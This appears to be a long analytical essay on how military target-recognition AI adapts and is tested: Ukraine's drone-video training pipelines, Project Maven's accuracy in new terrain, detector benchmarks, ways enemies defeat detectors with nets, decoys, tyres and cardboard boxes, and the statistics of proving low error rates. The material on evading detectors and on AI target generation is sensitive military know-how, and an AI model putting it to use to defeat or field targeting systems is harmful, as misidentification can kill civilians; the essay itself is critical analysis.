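Ukraine is the main example of a force adapting its machine perception during a war, though most public information about it comes from the Ukrainian government. Drones, cameras and infrared sensors supply video to DELTA, the software Ukrainian units use to share a picture of the battlefield. According to a ministry figure reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026), AI analyzes more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month.

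Annotators then mark what the frames show. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes Avengers Labs, a platform with five million labelled battlefield frames. That is about 3,000 times as many images as in KIIT-MiTA, the public military set. The number overstates the variety, because neighbouring frames from one flight are nearly identical, but Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov put the number of flights in the tens of thousands, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*.

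Companies use this material to train new models without taking it away. Besides Avengers Labs, they can use Brave1 Dataroom, which Gosselin-Malo (2026) describes in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* as a secure environment for training and validating algorithms. Developers can also try equipment alongside soldiers at the Iron Range, a test ground that hosted more than 550 tests in its first year, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. Units then fly with the new versions, and their video supplies the next round of training data, which the ministry adds to daily.

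Russian forces respond by jamming the radio links between drones and pilots, hanging nets over vehicles and welding metal sheds onto tanks, which changes the tanks' outline. Ukraine uses dozens of AI systems at the front, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine opens AI dataroom with real battlefield data for defense companies* lists finding camouflaged equipment and navigating under jamming among their tasks. The best evidence that retraining works would be a comparison of detection rates against a particular disguise before and after an update, but Ukraine does not appear to have published one.

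The available figures are less direct. The ministry supplied the first three, and UNITED24 Media the last:

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy equipment identified in video, 2025 | About 70% | False alarms, and equipment nobody saw |
| Time to detect one object, 2025 | 2.2 seconds | Whether the detection was correct |
| Enemy targets identified, 2026 | About 70% | False alarms, and targets nobody saw |
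| Time from an idea to a real-world trial, 2026 | Weeks | Time from a new disguise to a better model |

The unchanged 70% might mean that engineers kept pace with Russian countermeasures, or that the ministry repeated an old number. Its meaning also depends on what it is a share of. Suppose 100 launchers are in an area, analysts eventually find 60 of them in the video, and the software marks 42 of those. The software has identified 70% of the known launchers but only 42% of all of them, and better Russian camouflage could lower the second figure without changing the first.

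None of these figures is a hit rate, the share of drones that strike their targets. Neither independent measurements of hit rates for AI-guided drones nor the usual time between retrained versions seems to be public.

Ukraine's allies will probably adapt more slowly than Ukraine with the same data. In September 2026 Britain became the first foreign government to gain access to Avengers Labs. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine releases the data only after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The delay matters little for learning what a tank looks like, but the data could lack a disguise that Russian crews adopted last week.

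### What an update does to earlier tests

Suppose engineers retrain the launcher detector on video of launchers under nets. The new version finds more netted launchers but may do worse on bare ones, and the earlier test result, 40 found out of 50, applies only to the old version. Engineers should test the new version on the same stored images, which they can do within hours. But they cannot learn from stored images whether the new model runs too slowly on the drone's computer or whether crews misread the boxes it draws.

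Frequent updates also create more chances to introduce new faults. If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that a quick check misses, a force that updates weekly for half a year has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.98²⁶) of fielding at least one. Updating only once keeps that chance at 2% but leaves the original faults in place for longer.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the Pentagon's first AI chief suggests qualifying people in combat units to test updates on the spot, since sending every version to a central facility would be too slow in wartime. This would be much faster, but a unit can test only against the vehicles and disguises it has available, and soldiers who badly want the new version are not ideal judges of it.

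### Errors that return no correct label

To adapt a detector, engineers need to learn which of its answers were wrong, and that is often hard in war. If the detector misses a launcher, nobody will know unless the launcher fires or somebody else sees it. A false alarm may be recorded as a success. Suppose drones strike 50 objects that the detector marked as launchers, of which 40 are launchers and ten are fuel tankers. If the wrecks are unrecognizable and engineers accept the detector's labels, they will record 50 successes. The next training set will then contain ten burning tankers marked "launcher" and none of the launchers that the drones flew past, and retraining on it could make the detector worse.

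A force can reduce the problem by sending a second drone to inspect what the first one hit, and by having analysts search a random sample of the video where the detector found nothing. Both measures use drones and people that commanders will want for other work. Some errors also come from outside the model. Outdated intelligence appears to have contributed to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and retraining a detector would not have corrected that.

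In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, Central Command used Claude, running inside the Maven targeting system, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's object identifications were correct. Because the programme is secret, outsiders can hardly confirm what insiders know. But if they are right, the Pentagon fielded the system early without collecting the information it would need to adapt.

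### The first day of a war

A force that adapts to its enemy is still out of date some of the time. If the enemy changes its disguise every 30 days and engineers need six days to respond, the fielded model is outdated about 20% of the time. If the enemy changes every eight days, the model is outdated 75% of the time, and if it changes more often than every six days, the engineers never catch up. Hegseth's aim of updating faster than the enemy can adapt is therefore sound, but achieving it depends on the enemy's speed as well as the Pentagon's.

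On the first day of a war, the force has no feedback from that war and may also be at its busiest. Epic Fury had about 1,000 targets on its first day, and averaged about 340 strikes a day over the whole 38-day campaign. An enemy can exploit this by saving a disguise or a new weapon for the opening attack. Early fielding may even help the enemy, because foreign intelligence services have more chances to study a system in daily peacetime use.

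Supporters can answer that a force can start learning before it has to fight. Hegseth's quarterly mock battles are meant to provide such practice, though like other tests they include only the tricks that somebody has thought of. The January strategy also includes a project to speed up simulation. Allies can learn from Ukraine's war as well. Zavadska (2026) reports in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* that a dataset NATO and Ukrainian users can train AI on gained more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage in June 2026. The footage should help most against Russian equipment in terrain like eastern Ukraine's, and much less in a naval war in the Pacific.

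### Evaluation capacity and the cost of delay

Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many of the old barriers long overdue, but they object that the Pentagon sped up adoption without building the capacity to check what it adopts. (Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.) In May 2026 the department raised the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight, with no matching increase in evaluators. The office that oversees operational testing has lost about half of its staff and stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes, which lightens the load on the staff who remain.

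The department relies mostly on benchmarks that suppliers provide. In the latest public comparison, from 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps found that Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven may have improved greatly since then, but the department has no independent way to measure how much. Congress authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight subcommittee, but the department did not set up any of them by its deadline. It also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating the leading projects in its strategy for faster fielding.

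Security reviews, which establish whether software endangers a network, can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the reviewed version is often obsolete. Kane and Chaudhry would replace these reviews with provisional approval and continuous monitoring. They would still require an independent evaluation of whether the system does its job, repeated for each new version. They also argue that testing speeds adoption, because operators avoid tools they distrust. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, similarly recommends accepting more operational risk and discarding failures quickly, but modernizing tests instead of eliminating them.

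Supporters of early fielding can reply that delay also harms people, though no audit counts them. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that treating AI as a subject for more research instead of using it widely has its own downsides. Its examples are contracts, maintenance and supply chains, where people can usually correct mistakes.

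The argument can also hold for targeting. Suppose 100 launchers pass beneath the drones in each month of a four-month war, and crews watching video find 60 of them. A new detector would find 80, but it has a one-in-five chance of having a hidden flaw, in which case it would find only 40. If the detector is flawed, a test will reveal it and the force will keep relying on the crews.

| Choice | Launchers found in four months, on average |
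|---|---|
| Keep the old method | 240 |
| Test for three months, then decide | 256 |
| Field at once, and never notice a flaw | 288 |
| Field at once, and notice a flaw after a month | 300 |
| Test for one week, then decide | 300 |

Three months of testing does worse here than fielding a detector that nobody ever checks. This is the simplest argument for speed. But a week of testing does as well as fielding at once with good feedback, and better than doing so without feedback. The table also counts only launchers. If the flaw made an armed drone attack fuel tankers, going back to the old method after a month would not undo the deaths, and the week of testing would be clearly better.

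### Where adaptation works best

Early fielding works best when feedback is frequent, errors are cheap and engineers can retest quickly. Uses of the same technology differ widely on all three:

| Use | Feedback | Cost of an error | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone in a long air campaign | Often within minutes | Usually one cheap drone | Fast, against copies of enemy drones |
| Unarmed drone searching for launchers | Days, if somebody checks | An analyst's time, or a missed launcher | Fast for known disguises |
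| Target list for the first day of a war | None from that war beforehand | Possibly many civilian deaths | Slow, since somebody must check each place |

Ukraine's interceptors come closest to the ideal case for fielding early and adapting. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that the newest ones intercept and destroy targets autonomously. Russia launches attack drones so often that engineers can compare two versions of the software within weeks. If an interceptor misses, the attacking drone may go on to kill people, but another interceptor may get a chance to stop it first.

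The ministry also wants to put machine vision on every drone at the front as quickly as possible. Drones that attack vehicles and people on the ground provide poorer feedback, because a drone that explodes on its target stops filming on impact. A wrong identification can also kill a civilian, or a Ukrainian soldier in a captured Russian vehicle. Ukraine has accepted these risks while fighting an invasion, when delay also kills people every day. A country at peace loses less by waiting a few weeks for a test, and it has no battlefield of its own to learn from.

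## Does recognition hold up in untrained conditions?

A force without a battlefield of its own has to train its detectors in one set of conditions and use them in another. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described how an experimental missile detector performed after such a change. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the software did well at first on data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25% of the time but confident that it was right 90% of the time, which Simpson blamed on the training data.

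A higher confidence threshold would not have made this detector reliable. Suppose the 90% was its average score over 100 answers. For the average to reach 0.9, at least 50 answers must have scored above 0.8. Only 25 answers were right, so even if an operator had discarded everything below 0.8, at least half of the remaining answers would have been wrong.

The Air Force does not appear to have published a report on the test or disclosed the type of model, the number of images or the accuracy before the change. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so outsiders cannot tell which change caused the drop in accuracy. The test is also more than five years old. It shows that accuracy can collapse while confidence stays high, but not how often this happens or whether current models would do the same.

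### Civilian detectors on military scenes

A European project called STORE has published much fuller results. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, presented in May 2026 by researchers from companies and institutes in six countries, reports how eight families of detectors trained on civilian images performed on military scenes. Only the project's partners have access to these scenes, so no public model can have been trained on them.

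The test set has 3,316 frames from 80 videos. It contains 10,683 labelled objects, about half people and half vehicles. The vehicles include Soviet-designed tanks, howitzers and armoured carriers as well as ordinary cars and vans. The team filmed 654 of the frames from the air at a military site in Fontevraud, France, and the other 2,662 from the ground near Kongsberg, Norway. Some scenes have snow or rain, and trees hide parts of some objects.

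Six of the families are versions of YOLO, a popular line of fast detectors. The other two use transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The researchers first ran every model as released. They then trained each further on VisDrone, a civilian set of drone images from Chinese cities and suburbs, and ran it again. The table gives the range of average precision across the best versions of each family.

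| Test | As released | After training on VisDrone |
|---|---|---|
| From the air | 13.3–18.7% | 16.5–27.1% |
| From the ground | 22.3–29.7% | 10.6–21.9% |
| Small objects | 3.2–7.9% | 4.9–8.1% |
| Medium objects | 22.6–33.8% | 15.9–23.7% |
| Large objects | 50.4–58.9% | 16.1–39.7% |

The first two rows count a detection as correct if its box overlaps the annotator's by at least half. The rows for object size use a stricter measure, which averages the results over required overlaps from 50% to 95%. This penalizes some detections that would be good enough for a soldier. If a tank's barrel takes up a quarter of the annotated length, a box around the hull alone overlaps by 75%, which counts as a hit at the lower thresholds and a miss at the higher ones. The researchers found some errors of this kind and doubted that they mattered in practice.

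Small objects, which cover less than 32 by 32 pixels, were by far the hardest, and no model exceeded 10% on those filmed from the air. A drone searching a wide area will see mostly small objects, because a seven-metre tank shrinks to 32 pixels once a 640-pixel-wide image shows 140 metres of ground.

Training on VisDrone improved recognition from the new viewpoint, the air, but worsened it from the ground. One version of RT-DETR, a transformer model, improved from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial images but dropped from 26.9% to 18.9% on ground images. The largest YOLO11 model's score on ground images fell by more than half, from 26.7% to 10.6%. VisDrone contains many small objects seen from above, which may be why the models became worse at recognizing large ones.

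The results offer modest support for broad pretraining. Released models trained on larger or more varied collections scored 27% to 29% overall, compared with 22% to 25% for the ordinary YOLO versions. But D-FINE, a transformer model trained only on the same civilian collection as those YOLO versions, reached 26%, so model design probably accounts for part of the difference.

The study has several limits. All the aerial images come from France and all the ground images from Norway, so the gap between the two viewpoints may partly reflect the snow, the terrain or the cameras. The researchers merged every vehicle into one class, so "vehicle" would be a correct label for both a T-72 tank and a family car. A detector that passed this test might still be unable to tell a launcher from a fuel tanker. Nobody in the videos was using decoys or trying to deceive a camera. The researchers conclude that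 training on military images is still crucial, which is plausible, but they did not test a model trained on such images, so they could not measure how much it would help.

### Project Maven in desert, jungle and snow

Project Maven, the US programme whose detectors feed the Maven targeting platform, has worked in more kinds of terrain than any test set covers. In its first field trial, in late 2017, it searched video from a small drone in the Middle East. UAS Vision reported that it correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% just over a week into the trial, after several software updates.

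Later accounts of the early years are less favorable. They draw on *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who interviewed many of the people who built and used the system. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, describes the system's use in Somalia, where special forces at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, though more than half of its detections were still wrong. This need not contradict the figures from the Middle East, because none of these accounts defines its measure, and a detector could find 80% of the real objects and still raise more false alarms than correct detections.

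Moving the software to new terrain hurt its performance more. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30% of the time in the Philippines, according to another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). In Afghanistan people had stood out against dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines they walked in front of thick green jungle. Someone who can recognize a person in a desert can normally do so in a forest. The models had evidently learned to use people's contrast with the ground as well as their shape.

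Snow caused similar trouble in early 2022, when American staff began using Maven to find Russian forces in Ukraine. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The staff collected more satellite images and had suppliers retrain the models overnight, partly on images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The retrained models began to find vehicles, but neither Manson nor the reviewers give an accuracy percentage for snow before or after the retraining.

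The 18th Airborne Corps' 2024 comparison gives only one overall score each for Maven (about 60%) and human analysts (84%). *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* adds that Maven's training data came mostly from deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere. The 60% average is therefore of little use for predicting Maven's accuracy in a particular campaign. For example, software that is right 75% of the time in deserts and 30% of the time in forests would average 60% on a test with two-thirds desert images and one-third forest images.

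No newer accuracy figure for the detectors seems to be public. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) reports that the platform's performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but its figures are for speed and staffing. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine, it was still producing ten false detections for every square kilometre it searched. At that rate, searching 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections. If the area held 50 launchers and Maven found them all, fewer than 5% of its detections would be launchers.

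Recognition on board a weapon has proved harder still. Manson reports that Maven's models, retrained on a huge collection of images of Chinese ships, could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer from a drone, but that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on those drones. She attributes this partly to late software and the difficulty of fitting it to many kinds of aircraft. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that Ukrainian and Russian drones with machine vision could keep homing on a target after losing their radio link but could not independently tell targets apart. Ukraine has since reported interceptors that work autonomously, though a drone against the sky is easier to pick out than a vehicle under trees.

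### Measuring the effect of light and weather

Testers can often measure how natural changes in conditions affect a system before it goes into use. *AegisBench* (2026) did this for software that looks for people from the air in search and rescue. Every model found more than 74% of the people in clear images, but found no one when the exposure was reduced by 4.5 stops, to about one twenty-third of the original light.

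An operator watching the darkened video would see no boxes, just as they would if nobody were there. But the test revealed the failure in advance, and a force could use such results to set a minimum light level for each detector. Thorough testing works best for conditions like low light, because physics determines how dark an image can get and no opponent is looking for a kind of darkness the testers missed.

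Comparisons between conditions can still mislead. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) tested car detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The detectors appeared to improve as the snow became heavier, although falling snow adds noise to the data. This was probably because the frames with heavy snow happened to contain easier objects, such as closer or larger ones. To measure how snow affects the launcher detector, a tester should compare snowy and clear images in which the launchers are about the same size and distance away. The STORE researchers could not separate viewpoint from location for much the same reason.

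### Changes the enemy makes

Snow falls regardless of how it affects a detector, but an enemy can look for the conditions in which the detector performs worst. Suppose that the launcher detector finds 90% of launchers in the open, 70% under trees and 20% under a certain kind of net. A test with equal numbers of each gives 60%. If the enemy discovers how well the net works and can afford to cover every launcher with one, the detector will find only 20%. A good average over many conditions is useful evidence in peacetime, but against a capable enemy, the result in the worst condition that the enemy can cheaply create matters more.

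Camouflage hides the features a detector relies on, and usually causes misses. Altering a vehicle, as Russian crews do when they weld metal sheds onto tanks, replaces familiar features with new ones, so the detector may miss the vehicle or misclassify it. Battle damage can have the same effect. *Point, click, destroy* mentions that Maven's models performed poorly on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Unusual movement or posture can also defeat a model trained on only a few kinds of target behavior.

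Decoys copy the features that a detector has learned, so better training on real launchers may not help against a good decoy, and could even increase the detector's confidence when it mistakes the decoy for a launcher. The engineers need a feature that the real launcher has and the decoy lacks, such as engine heat, and a sensor that can measure it. They also need examples of the decoy, or at least a good idea of how the enemy builds it.

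In a well-known American trial, Marines evaded a detector with simple tricks that would not have fooled a human guard. The detector used software from Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the Marines tried to approach it without being recognized. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Some Marines somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked behind branches from a fir tree. The software detected none of the eight Marines, according to Business Insider, which quotes Scharre's explanation that its developers had trained it on "humans walking".

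The Marines took only a day to find several different tricks that the software missed. The trial had only eight volunteers and was not a careful experiment. Its date is unclear, and the system may have improved since. Engineers could also have retrained the model to recognize people in boxes, but each new trick would have required new images.

The best-documented wartime case involving image recognition is ambiguous. In autumn 2023, after repeated Ukrainian drone attacks on the Engels air base, Russia began laying car tyres on its bombers, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later cited this as an example of a change that confuses computer vision, saying that many models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. According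 to Business Insider, some observers had thought the tyres were meant as shields, and they could have served both purposes.

Russia also painted decoy aircraft and covered them with tyres, according to Oleniak in *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires*. These decoys would complicate the obvious remedy of retraining a detector on bombers covered with tyres. The detector might learn that tyres in the shape of an aircraft indicate a bomber, and then mark the paintings as well. Moore was speaking about models in general and gave no test results, and there seems to be no public evidence that either the tyres or the paintings caused a weapon to miss.

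### More data from the field

Field data have the best record of the available remedies, but mainly against conditions and confusions that engineers have already seen. In 2017, Maven improved from 60% to 80% within days, using data from the same kind of drone over the same battlefield. Its performance later dropped in the Philippines, which shows that gains in one place may not carry over to another.

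Training a detector on images of look-alikes can reduce false alarms. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes an excavator detector that kept mistaking ground graders, another kind of construction machine, for excavators. When the researchers retrained it with separate classes for ground graders and other false detections, its precision rose from 81% to 91%, meaning that about nine of every 100 excavators it reported were wrong instead of 19. The same method could teach a launcher detector to tell launchers from fuel tankers. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the retrained model did well on the same airport construction site whose errors had suggested the new classes. Ground graders also aren't built to resemble excavators, as a decoy launcher would be built to resemble a real one.

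Collecting the data is often the hardest part. Training one of Maven's models might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. When the team wanted to build a submarine detector, it found that the navy was wiping the hard drives of its submarine-hunting aircraft after every mission. The team eventually got the navy to save the data, and added hundreds of thousands of recordings from other ships, buoys and port cameras. One defence official told Manson that the United States watches the Chinese military "all the time" to get training data. Such recordings show how Chinese ships look in peacetime, when their crews have less need to hide them and good reason not to reveal their best disguises.

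More data also cannot restore information that a sensor did not capture. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), by a former Finnish naval officer, argues that data limit military AI more than algorithms do, and cites a study in which models for sonar images failed because the sensor data were poor. A force with that problem needs better sensors and records before a larger training set.

### Synthetic images

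Synthetic images should help most when engineers know what will change and how it will look, as with the move from an oblique to an overhead view in the 2021 missile test. With an accurate three-dimensional model of the missile, a computer can draw any number of missiles from any angle and under many kinds of light, without anyone flying over a real one. Engineers can also vary distance, shadow and some kinds of weather.

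The evidence that synthetic images help is weaker than the reasoning. The STORE researchers recommend synthetic data and cite earlier successes, particularly with transformer models, but they did not test it themselves. The Air Force has not reported whether synthetic overhead views would have fixed its missile detector. Measuring how much synthetic images help would require training two otherwise identical detectors, one with them and one without, and comparing the two on real images from a place absent from both training sets.

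Synthetic images are least useful against an unexpected disguise. A model trained on images of a launcher under many patterns of netting may well be better at recognizing it under a new pattern. But synthetic images will help it detect a launcher parked inside a fake grain silo only if someone thought to include silos in them.

### Several sensors

A second sensor can remove some problems completely. Imaging radar provides its own illumination and works through cloud, so it would still produce images in darkness, where every model in *AegisBench* failed. Zhou and colleagues say it works in nearly all weather and light. But recognizing vehicles in radar images remains difficult. The images contain speckle, a grainy noise, and geometric distortions that make a vehicle look quite unlike its photograph, and a detector may fail when the vehicle turns. Jammers can also interfere with radar.

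Two sensors can also help against decoys, if a decoy that fools one does not fool the other. How much they help depends on how a force combines them. Suppose that a camera marks 80% of real launchers and 80% of inflatable ones, while a radar marks 70% of the real launchers and only 30% of the inflatables, which reflect less of its signal. If the two sensors make their errors independently, the results are:

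| Rule | Real launchers marked | Decoys marked |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 80% | 80% |
| Both sensors must agree | 56% | 24% |
| Either sensor is enough | 94% | 86% |

Requiring both sensors to agree removes most of the decoys but misses almost half of the launchers. Accepting a detection from either sensor finds nearly every launcher, along with even more decoys. An autonomous weapon would need something close to the first rule, while an analyst looking for a launcher that threatens an aircraft might prefer the second. An enemy can also respond to the second sensor by fitting metal reflectors to the decoys. This makes each decoy more expensive, which helps but doesn't solve the problem.

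### Vision-language models

Large vision-language models, which take images as well as text and answer in words, have learned from far more material than any military dataset contains. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on military vehicles without training them for the task. An ordinary detector first drew boxes around anything that might be a vehicle, and the vision-language model then labelled the contents of each box.

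One test used images of eight kinds of vehicle at different distances. When the models chose from a list of names and described the vehicle before answering, the best were right about 74% of the time at 1,000 metres and 73% at 2,000 metres. Between 3,000 and 5,000 metres, the best result dropped to 36%. CLIP, an older model, scored 18% at 1,000 metres and 1% at the longest range. Broader knowledge therefore seems to help models recognize vehicles they weren't specially trained on, as long as the image has enough detail.

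Other figures in the paper are harder to accept. When the models answered freely instead of choosing from a list, all 13 lost between 2.96 and 3.03 percentage points in simulated rain compared with the same scenes in clear weather. All 13 also scored between 5.97 and 6.05 points higher on synthetic desert scenes than on road scenes. Models whose accuracy ranged from about 5% to 64% are unlikely to change by almost exactly the same amount, and the paper does not explain why they did. The scoring of free answers was also lenient. For each kind of vehicle, the researchers matched the word a model used most often to the correct label, so a model that consistently gave the wrong name could still score well. Until another team repeats the experiment, its results on weather deserve little weight, and even those on distance need confirmation.

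The newest models in this test date from 2024. Current models are much more capable and may do better at long range, though no model can recover detail that the image doesn't contain. Ranasinghe and colleagues also considered the models they tested too slow for real-time use, and suggested using them to train smaller ones. In one of their examples, GPT-4o labelled a tank in heavy rain as a boat and gave its "curved hull" and the water around it as reasons. An operator might have found the wrong answer more convincing with that explanation than without it.

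A model that encodes general knowledge about the world might also flag things that an ordinary detector would miss, such as a cardboard box crossing a field by itself. That would help against tricks like the Marines', which worked because the detector could recognize only walking people. Ranasinghe and colleagues did not test decoys or deliberate disguises, so their results do not show whether such knowledge makes a model harder to deceive.

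## How much can a finite set of tests prove?

Even a test with decoys could include only a limited number of them, and a perfect score on a small test does not prove that the error rate is zero. Suppose an armed launcher drone encounters 300 fuel tankers in trials and attacks none. A drone that attacks one tanker in 500 on average would get through 300 such encounters without an error about 55% of the time. Testers need to know how high the true error rate could be despite the clean record.

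### The rule of three

Let p be the drone's chance of attacking any one tanker, and suppose the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance of no error in one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of no error in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

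After 300 error-free trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free trials. If the drone makes one error, it takes about 4,700 trials, and with two errors, about 6,300. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had seen no deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 operations.

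The bound is the highest failure rate that is plausible given the test record, and the true rate may be much lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. If a weapon has three components, each with 300 clean trials and so a bound of 1%, adding the bounds gives 3% for the weapon, but all three components are very unlikely to have failure rates as high as their bounds.

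Small samples also weaken claims about recall. The launcher detector found 40 of 50 launchers, which is weak support for the assurance case's claim that it finds at least 75% of them. A detector with a true rate of exactly 75% would find 40 or more out of 50 about 26% of the time. The same 80% score on 500 launchers would be strong evidence for the claim, because a 75% detector would find 400 or more less than 1% of the time.

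Video frames are often not independent trials. Suppose a system makes no errors on 3,000 frames, but the frames come from 30 flights, and the system either succeeds on every frame from a flight or fails on every one. The testers then have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Whether 3,000 trials is a lot depends on what each trial involves and what the tests must show. A computer can run a detector on 3,000 stored images in minutes, while 3,000 flights against a crew that is trying to hide could take months. A commander who wants fewer than one false alarm in a search of 50,000 images needs a rate below 1 in 50,000, and showing that would take about 150,000 images without a false alarm.

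### Failures too rare to test for

Some civil systems have to meet far stricter standards. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated in 1993 how long it would take to test software that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this standard runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. Testers can share the wait among several copies:

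| Copies on test | Expected time until one fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even then, the testers would have seen a single failure, which is too little evidence for a good estimate.

Fixing each bug as it is found and projecting the improvement forward may not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs at first and on less than 0.1% after several fixes. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to find. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

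Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern in failure data from a command-and-control system. Making it run 3.6 times as long between failures took almost 12 times as much testing. They also showed that, for an observer with no earlier opinion of a program, the chance that it will survive another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000.

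A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next system will meet its requirements. If all n of its earlier systems met theirs, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again for an observer who starts with no opinion. Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which is encouraging but far too low to support a claim about one failure in a billion.

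Despite these results, engineers may still be able to measure the reliability of a launcher detector. Few military perception systems have to meet the standard for airliners, and Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A force that would accept one wrong attack per 1,000 tankers needs about 3,000 trials without an error, which a well-funded programme could carry out.

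Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their earlier paper and stressed that it had never set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers now allow far more simulated testing than was practical in the early 1990s, but the result then depends on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers does so correctly. For example, three million synthetic images processed without an error would show a failure rate below one in a million on synthetic images, but would show little about real launchers if the simulator draws the nets wrongly.

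When testing can't support a requirement, Littlewood and Strigini see three options: use the system with limited confidence, don't use it, or openly set a looser requirement. They regard loosening the requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk. Officials can avoid that decision by accepting an analysis whose claims go beyond its evidence, and this still happens. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong, without anyone having acted in bad faith.

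### A failure rate belongs to a mix of conditions

All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use and arrive in the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini could find no method for predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in driverless cars' safety takes hundreds of millions of miles, and the result still covers only the kinds of roads, weather and traffic in which the cars drove.

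An illustrative calculation shows how much the mix can matter. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of familiar inputs and 75% of unfamiliar ones, which is how often the Air Force's missile detector was wrong after the change of sensor and angle. If 5% of inputs are unfamiliar, the overall failure rate is:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 75% = 4.7%

A test on familiar inputs alone would give a failure rate of 1%, however many trials it included. Unfamiliar inputs make up only 5% of all inputs but cause about four-fifths of the failures. Halving the failure rate on familiar inputs would lower the overall failure rate only to about 4.2%, while halving the share of unfamiliar inputs would lower it to about 2.9%.

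An enemy can raise the 5% by covering more vehicles with nets or attacking in worse light:

| Share of unfamiliar inputs (illustrative) | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 5% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 100% | 75% |

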